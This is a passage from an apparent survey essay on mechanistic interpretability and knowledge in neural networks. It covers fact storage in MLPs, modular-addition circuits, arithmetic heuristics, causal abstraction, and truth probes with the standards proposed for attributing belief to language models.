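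For the capacity result, Garcia and colleagues construct an MLP by formula. They fill the matrices on the input side with random numbers and make the last one a sum of outer products. When they look up a fact, the right answer gets a signal of about 1, and interference from the other facts is at most about

constant × √(F log F ÷ W)

The memory gives the right answers as long as the interference is smaller than the signal, so it can hold on the order of W ÷ log W facts. This assumes that keys and values are spread evenly in all directions. The embeddings of real models are more crowded, which increases the interference. Inside a transformer, the signal must also exceed the interference by a clear margin, because attention delivers a slightly distorted key. The construction shows what an MLP can do, but not how a trained MLP does it. The best formula found needs 6 to 10 times as many weights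 as an ordinarily trained MLP to store the same facts.

A network that used one neuron per fact would fall far short of this rate. A neuron needs one weight for each entry of the vector it reads and another for each entry of the vector it writes. In GPT-2 XL, both vectors have 1,600 entries, so each fact would take up 3,200 weights, and the model's MLP neurons could hold 307,200 facts, one each. At 2 bits per weight, the same 983 million weights could hold about 2 billion bits. If each fact picks out one of a thousand answers, which takes about 10 bits, that is nearly 200 million facts, about 640 times as many as with one neuron per fact. Even if a real model reached only a hundredth of that capacity, it would hold about six times as many facts as it has MLP neurons.

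The gap widens as models grow, because the number of weights in a neuron reserved for one fact rises with the width of the network, while the number of bits in a fact rises only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Theorists still use wasteful designs when they want something easy to analyse. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build a memory with three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, so a thousand subjects and a thousand answers take three million neurons. They note that a memory using embeddings that aren't perpendicular would need far fewer weights.

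The counting argument rules out a dedicated neuron for most facts, but it doesn't rule out entity neurons. Qwen2.5-7B has half a million MLP neurons, which is enough for one for each famous person and city, but not for each fact it knows about them.

### Four questions about location

Someone who asks where a network keeps the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could be asking any of four questions.

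- **Storage:** Which weights hold the connection between the tower and Paris?
- **Retrieval:** At which tokens and layers does the running model get from the tower's name to the city?
- **Change:** Which weights can an editor alter so that the model gives a different answer, under every phrasing and without damage to other facts?
- **Reading:** From which activations can a researcher tell what the answer will be?

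The place where a network stores a fact can also be the place to change it. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP in which they had stored a list of books and authors, so they already knew where the facts were. When they replaced the MLP with one that had 10% of the authors changed, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a test that covers the changed facts, the unchanged ones and paraphrases. The best of the usual editing methods scored 0.55.

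In an ordinary language model, the four answers can all be different. Retrieval may begin at the last token of the tower's name and involve half a dozen early layers. Editing may work best at a later layer that suits most facts. In Ministral-3-8B, the logit lens shows "Paris" at the word "of" only from layer 25. If the model resembles LLaMA and Qwen in this respect, it could have stopped processing the name long before that layer.

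Storage is the hardest of the four to test. Retrieval and reading concern a running model, and an edit can succeed without changing the original connection. The most direct experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with the passages about the tower and once without, and compare the weights. But every training step depends on the earlier ones, so the two models would probably differ slightly almost everywhere, and most of the differences would be unrelated to the tower.

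## Circuits: knowledge as a procedure

A model that can work out 17 times 24 does not need to store the answer, so there may be no stored fact to find in its weights. On the circuit account, this kind of knowledge is a procedure, and a network has it if a circuit of connected components carries out the steps. Unlike Ryle's account of skill, the circuit account makes a claim about what happens inside the network. The clearest evidence for that claim comes from a task much simpler than multiplication.

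### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network first memorized the training questions and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

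By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, much as a clock face does with hours, and adds the angles. For a number *a*, the embedding supplies cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), where w is 2π*k* ÷ 113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. Attention and the MLP layer then combine the values for the two numbers:

cos(w(*a* + *b*)) = cos(w*a*) cos(w*b*) − sin(w*a*) sin(w*b*)

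sin(w(*a* + *b*)) = sin(w*a*) cos(w*b*) + cos(w*a*) sin(w*b*)

For each possible answer *c*, the last matrices use a similar identity to compute

score of *c* = cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

An ordinary clock has 12 numbers, 30 degrees apart. To add 10 and 3, we take the angles 300 and 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the angle for 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

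With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's own score to separate them reliably. The network solves this by using five circles at once, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines, and the error rose by only 3%. These results would be hard to explain if the circle were just a convenient description of a list of memorised answers.

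Block's lookup table was too big to build, but a table for this task would need only 12,769 entries. A table with only the training questions would have no answers for the remaining 70%, and the network was much like that early in training. The circuit formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new questions stayed low. The network lost its memorised answers only afterwards, under a training rule that keeps weights small. So for thousands of passes it had much of the procedure but not the ability. Someone who takes knowledge to be an ability will say that the network didn't yet know how to add, but the circuit account allows that it partly did.

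*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the trained network as having learned the principle that modular addition amounts to rotating points on a circle. The network does follow that principle, but its activations represent numbers and angles, and nothing Nanda and colleagues found represents the principle itself. In this respect it is like a cyclist who can keep her balance but can't state the rule for doing so.

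Other networks have learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found these trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers given as pictures. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks trained on modular multiplication also add on a circle, but they add exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. If we label the numbers by their exponents, the network uses few frequencies. It had seemed to use every frequency at once because earlier researchers looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order. So weights that look like a jumble, as they did to Ramsey and colleagues, may look that way only because of how we describe them.

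### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, the attention weights depended on the tokens, as usual. In others, attention always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both kinds learned the task, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first typically used the method above, which they call the Clock, while the second typically used a method they call the Pizza, because it uses points inside the circle.

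The Pizza method takes the average of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the point halfway between them is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. (For some pairs the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle turns the extra half turn into a full one.) The scores differ by one factor:

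Clock: cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(w(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This distance is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, so the Pizza method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got over 90%. With a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

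Both networks can add modulo 59, so on the ability account they know the same thing. In the same way, two children both know that 9 + 6 = 15 even if one counts on her fingers and the other first makes ten. If the knowledge *is* the procedure, the networks know different things, though that conclusion depends on how much detail we count as part of the procedure. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a whole number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each neuron is active for a set of candidate answers, and neurons with different frequencies are active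 for different sets. The right answer is the one that all the sets have in common.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there were two methods. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They found the same pattern across hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the standard example of one skill with two procedures was a mistake. One could still create a real example by building a Clock network by hand, and the question about the children would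 then apply to it.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four open models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced activations with those from other arithmetic prompts to see which components affected the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit of heads and MLP layers kept 96% of the model's performance when every other component was held at its average output.

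About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to do arithmetic, and most of them respond to simple patterns. One neuron is most active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Several patterns apply to 226 − 68, and each makes "158" a little more probable. Together they are usually enough to produce the right answer. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons were present but gave the right answer slightly less support than when it got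 a problem right.

The team concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised table. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a very different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), although two of their three models were among those the team had studied. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which rises as the numbers get larger and winds around circles, for instance once every 10 or every 100. The models add two numbers by using the Clock method on this helix.

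The two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is both a rule of thumb and a detector for one position on the circle that repeats every 10. If a neuron for results between 150 and 160 is also active, the only result that fits both is 158. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Whether we call this an algorithm depends on how orderly we expect an algorithm to be.

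Whether a method generalises depends on whether the same steps would work on inputs unlike those in training, not on whether it is a proper algorithm or a set of heuristics. The network that adds using trigonometry can handle only 113 different numbers, while Llama 3, which uses heuristics, can add far more. Rules about particular ranges of results don't help beyond those ranges, whereas column-by-column addition works for numbers of any length. In the four models that Nikankin's team studied, tokens can contain several digits, which makes working column by column harder, and the prompts left no room to write out any steps. Current models can write out steps or run a program, so how they add in a single pass matters less to what they can do.

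### Planetary orbits and a picture of a skull

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well has learned a general law behind its predictions. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict very accurately where a planet would go next. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data about the force acting on each planet. Its predictions of the force were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have predicted it easily. A program that searched for a formula to fit those predictions produced a meaningless expression, which changed when the fine-tuning data came from other solar systems.

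Vafa and colleagues compare this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Kepler could predict orbits from their shape decades before anyone knew the law of force that explains them. The comparison also suggests a more charitable reading of the result, that the model may know how planets move without using forces, perhaps through a set of heuristics. The training task never required forces, and a planet's path so far is enough to determine the rest of its ellipse. The model apparently lacks the knowledge that would let it move from orbits to forces, and its predictions of orbits alone would never have revealed that.

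*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour matches even more closely. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its brightness or colour, so it draws one picture. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing among random variations. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The two networks for a skull produce practically the same image. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as how far the mouth is open. Similar changes to the trained network distort the skull haphazardly, and several unconnected parts of that network do work that one part could do.

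These networks' outputs match at every point, so no test of drawing ability can tell them apart. Ryle's distinction between skill and habit can still be applied, because a skilled person adjusts to new circumstances, and the bred network would be much easier to adapt to a skull with its mouth open. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training always leads to disorder. A network that draws one picture never receives a new input, so an orderly method has no advantage there. Modular addition has a regular pattern, and training on it while favoring small weights produced an orderly circuit.

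### From Dallas to Austin

Some knowledge seems to combine stored facts with a procedure. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparsely active units, much like those in a sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the MLP layers, and calculated how much each active unit contributed to later ones and to the output. They then grouped units with similar labels.

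The resulting graph has a path from "Dallas" to a group of units for Texas. Those units, together with others that favour naming a capital, lead to "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the units for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Activating units for the Byzantine Empire instead led to "Constantinople". This is much better evidence than the graph, because a shortcut from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce Sacramento. The step that finds the capital must work on different places, including some that are not American states. So the model doesn't need to store the fact that Dallas is in the state whose capital is Austin. It can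 combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin when the question comes up. In this case, the circuit account and the storage account are both partly right.

The method leaves a lot unexplained. The substitute units only approximate the MLP layers, and the graph counts the difference as error. The method takes the proportions that attention computes as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. The published diagrams also leave out most of the units that were active. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts, they say, the method captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

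### Causal abstraction

The Dallas experiment follows a general method. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate step, find a state of the network that might correspond to that step, change that state, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this method into a definition of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm.

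Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to small children and chimpanzees. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one of them matches. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Determine whether the shapes match.
2. Determine whether the faces match.
3. Answer yes if the first two results agree.

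A network might always answer correctly without going through these steps. An **interchange intervention** tests this by patching in activations from a different input. Suppose both pairs match in the first input, so the answer is yes. In a second input, the shapes match but the faces don't. The researcher patches the activations that supposedly encode step 2 from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should change to no. If those activations have nothing to do with the faces, the answer should stay the same.

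The algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of the network if predictions of this kind hold for every such change:

translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the translated change

The translation matches each value of a variable in the algorithm, such as "the faces match", with the activations that encode it. In the simplest case, each variable corresponds to its own group of neurons. Geiger and others looked for such groups in a network trained on this task and found none. When they allowed the translation to rotate the activations first, so that a variable could correspond to directions rather than neurons, the three-step algorithm fitted the network.

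### More than one algorithm for one network

A causal test tells us less about a network if more than one algorithm can pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour, several ways to interpret the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests.

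The choice of translation creates a further problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that determines whether the shapes match and then computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it determines whether the faces match. But anyone who knows the final answer and whether the shapes match can deduce whether the faces do. If the translation includes that deduction, the circuit counts as carrying out all three steps. The corresponding interventions are strange, though, because to change only the result for the shapes, a researcher also has to replace the rule that computes the final answer.

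*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, essentially any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, provided the network is big enough and its layers lose hardly any information. Roughly speaking, such a translation can recover the input from the activations and run the algorithm on it. Goldstein and Levinstein had a similar worry about powerful probes on the Othello network. Sutter and colleagues even found a perfect fit between language models with random weights and an algorithm for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task those models couldn't do at all.

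One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Besides avoiding the theorem, this restriction makes sense because each component of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can easily use information that such sums can extract. But some small recurrent networks store information in ways that no rotation would reveal, and the restriction does not help to choose between two circuits that both have simple translations.

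Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there is a single ideal explanation of how a network behaves, and that researchers can get closer to it. They distinguish explanations that only produce the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate steps also match its activations, layer by layer. The distinction is useful, and requiring the second kind would rule out a Clock explanation of a Pizza network. But it doesn't answer Sutter's team, because someone still has to say which activations correspond to "the faces match", and that requires a translation.

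Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They are inclined to say that a network carries out every algorithm that fits it under some translation, but that few of these algorithms explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs beyond those used to find the explanation. If a child solves the task with faces and can also tell up from down, the three-step algorithm predicts that she will solve it with arrows. A translation tailored to a fixed list of inputs supports no such prediction. Geiger's team cites work by Jing Huang and colleagues on whether a price lies between two numbers, in which variables found with linear translations helped to predict how a model would do on altered versions of the task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. This seems to be the best of the replies, because researchers can check the predictions. Several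 algorithms may still predict equally well, and sometimes these will just describe one process in more or less detail, as McCracken's team says of the Clock and the Pizza.

The algorithm we choose to describe a network also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a network follows the three steps perfectly, except that it treats one pair of different faces as matching. A longer algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network better. Under the simple algorithm, the network knows how to compare faces but misrepresents one pair, whereas under the longer one it makes no error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, less accurate description can be the better explanation, for instance if it predicts more or if further training would remove the exception. The choice is less obvious for Llama 3's arithmetic. "It adds, but sometimes makes mistakes" is the simpler description,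 but only the list of heuristics helps predict which sums it will get wrong.

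## What probes can establish about knowledge and belief

Working out a network's whole algorithm takes a lot of effort, so most claims about what a model believes rest on probes. Even if a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, concluding that the model knows which are true requires several assumptions that the probe's success doesn't support by itself.

### From decoding to belief

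The argument goes through five claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is **decodable**: a probe can predict it from the activations. | Accuracy on examples outside the probe's training set |
| It is **encoded**: the probe succeeds because of what the network computed, and not because of what the probe learned by itself. | Comparison with the same probe on random labels or on an untrained network |
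| It is **represented**: the activations stand for this property and not for another that usually goes with it. | Examples in which the two properties come apart, and cases of error |
| It is **used**: the network relies on it to produce its output. | Interventions that remove or change it |
| The model **believes** it. | Signs that the state fits with the model's other states and guides what it does, as a belief would |

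A probe might correctly label the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as true without showing that the model knows it. A powerful probe might learn some geography from its own training examples. The activations might encode only that the sentence resembles many sentences on the web. The model might compute that the statement is true but not use the result, or use it only to answer true-or-false questions and still give Rome as the location when a tourist asks where to see the tower.

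Saying that activations encode a property of a text means little unless we also ask how easy the property is to read. A network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the property than the text does:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; text)

As with the Othello network, a powerful enough probe might compute the property itself. The network contributes by putting the property into a form that a simple probe can read.

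### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does by itself, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has to say whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it, so "dog" might be a verb and "run" an adverb wherever they occur. The network's training can't have prepared it for these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

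selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on real parts of speech and 70% on random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% and 92%. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Since it can learn almost any labelling, its 97% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones on parts of speech, at similar accuracy. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, selectivity can be about as high as possible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that were right at least 99.97% of the time about whether a running count was odd or even, while control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

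Selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt in place of a classifier. On a control task that gives each word a random part of speech, the method scored 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that activations identify the word, and the word determines the label in the control task, so the activations contain what the probe needs. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it one label in every context. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, and a probe might be bad at that but good at working out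 the grammar of a sentence.

The equivalent worry with truth probes is that the probe learns facts from its labels. Testing it on a different subject largely rules this out, because a probe trained only on statements about cities can't have learned from its labels whether copper is a metal.

### Properties that a network doesn't use

A network can encode a property that its task doesn't require, for example if it preserves most of its input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they chose the training data so that a property such as tense made no difference to the answer. Probes could read the property from these networks about as well as from the others, even when the networks had learned all their word vectors from scratch and so couldn't have inherited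 it from earlier training. In networks the team trained on artificial strings, probes could detect an irrelevant property well above chance, even if it was distributed at random.

As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, a method that doesn't intervene can't by itself reveal whether a network makes use of the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues therefore tried removing it, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, and deleted the part of each activation vector along the probe's direction *w*, which has length 1:

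h′ = h − (w · h)w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. They passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and looked at how its predictions changed. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions, since losing any part of a vector may do some harm.

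The repetition matters because a property can be present more than once. Suppose that a model writes 1 for plural and −1 for singular in two entries of a vector, as in (1, 1, 5), and that a probe reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, 1, 5), and the model can still use the second entry to tell that the noun is plural. If the output doesn't change, that doesn't show that the model never used the property. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is no test of whether a network needs it.

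Elazar and colleagues found that high probing accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used that property to predict words. They tested this by deleting the directions associated with the property and checking whether the predictions got worse. A related property may lie partly along the same directions, so worse predictions show that the model used something there, but not necessarily the property the researchers had in mind.

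### Supervised truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. Each probe was a small neural network that received the activation vector at the last token of a statement. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well. This is good evidence that the activations encode something that correlates with truth across subjects.

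Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts when the training data included 550 negated statements about companies. Herrmann and Levinstein later reported that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method.

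Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found that truth takes up two dimensions in several models. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation vector that depends on truth is then roughly

*t*G + *ts*P

where G and P are two directions, which we can take to be perpendicular. The product *ts* is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so P records whether the two places go together, whatever the sentence says about them. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish G from P and learns their sum. On a negated statement its reading is

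*t*(G − P) · (G + P) = *t*(|G|² − |P|²)

which is zero if G and P are equally long and has the wrong sign if P is longer. A probe trained on both kinds of statement could find G alone. This doesn't explain why the extra negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little, though they worked with a different model and a more complicated probe.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They then asked a model whether statements were true and, by shifting its activations along this direction, could make it treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is much more direct evidence that the model uses the direction than the probe's accuracy is. But they too found different directions for closely related kinds of statement, such as affirmative and negated claims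 about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement rather than with a single feature.

Better data can solve the problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a harder problem, which is that researchers can train and test probes only on statements they can label with confidence. Those statements are all easy to check and widely accepted, so a probe for "true and easy to check online" would score just as well as a probe for truth. Nobody can confidently label a disputed claim like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but disputed claims are the ones on which a model's opinion would be interesting.

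### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels altogether with a method they published in 2022, **contrast-consistent search**. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method runs both through the model and records a vector for each. It also subtracts the average vector of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not". The probe then assigns a probability *p⁺* to the statement and *p⁻* to its negation, and training minimises the average of

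(1 − *p⁺* − *p⁻*)² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so the method can't determine which side is "true". Researchers have to decide that afterwards, and accuracy can therefore never fall below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the loss also pushes a probability of 0.6 towards 0.99 however unsure the model is, so the result can't measure the model's degree of belief.

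Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many data sets, and the probes tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Average accuracy was 84.8% for the best model but 62.1% for GPT-J, the only one built like today's chat models. On LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann trained linear probes to a nearly perfect loss of 0.002 to 0.004, but the probes were only 53% to 56% accurate. The probes evidently tracked something other than truth that switches between a statement and its negation.

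Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that this can always happen. For any yes-or-no property of the pairs, such as whether a coin landed heads when the researcher wrote the pair down, a probe can give the statement 1 and its negation 0 if the answer is yes, and the reverse if it is no. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. A real probe can learn only properties that the activations encode, but they encode a great many. In one experiment, the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and the method learned to tell the two words apart instead of good reviews from bad ones.

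### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that earlier work had required too little to count something as a belief, and they proposed four standards. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and something can meet one of them without being a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the decoded states are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. "True and easy to check online" meets this on any data that researchers can label.
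- **Coherence:** the states are logically consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to compound sentences. "True in a world just like ours except that Rome is the capital of France" is perfectly coherent.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding works for every subject. So does a direction for "this sentence contains a negation", which is the same for cities and for medicines.
- **Use:** the model relies on the states, in the way one relies on beliefs, to choose its output. A direction that merely favours the word "True" over "False" would pass a simple test of this, since reversing it changes the model's verdict on every statement.

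Combining the standards excludes more than any one of them does. Nobody can check whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so neither "it is even" nor "it is odd" is both true and easy to check. A probe for "true and easy to check" would therefore give both statements a probability near zero and fail the test of coherence. A researcher could exclude the direction for the word "True" with a test that Herrmann and Levinstein suggest. The model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, while the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation has influenced its practical advice, not just its verdict on a sentence.

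One might object to the standard of accuracy because a model trained only on lies would have false beliefs as a result of its training. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this as a philosophical point, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test than reasonableness, and because true beliefs would help explain why a model performs well. They also admit that they require uniformity for the researchers' benefit. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to look for its beliefs about a new subject.

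### Tests of the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four by probing the residual stream and individual attention heads. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to models on undemanding accounts such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief only by the role a state plays.

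This is the most complete case for belief so far, but the result on uniformity is weaker than it sounds, because training a probe on many subjects at once selects a direction that works for all of them. The model may not rely on that direction in every subject.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked at coherence in more detail. They trained probes on 12 open models to sort statements into true, false and neither. The statements in the last category were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*". On the logic they adopt, such a statement can be true only if *P* is true, so its probability of being true must not exceed that of *P*. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four constraints of this kind, but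 the violations were usually small. Correcting them typically meant changing each probability by 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

People's degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability exactly either, so near-coherence is probably the right standard. But the researchers trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow the same logic, so the labels may account for some of the coherence.

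They also asked whether the readings predict behaviour. For each belief *P*, they calculated

stability of *P* = share of the model's other non-rejected statements *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) stays above the threshold for belief

and compared pairs of beliefs to which the probe had given similar probabilities. When a simulated user disagreed three times in a row, the model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The margin of error excluded zero in that direction in only 11 of them. The pattern is suggestive, since a reading with no connection to the model's beliefs would have no reason to predict how firmly it sticks to an answer.

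### Different prompts, different directions

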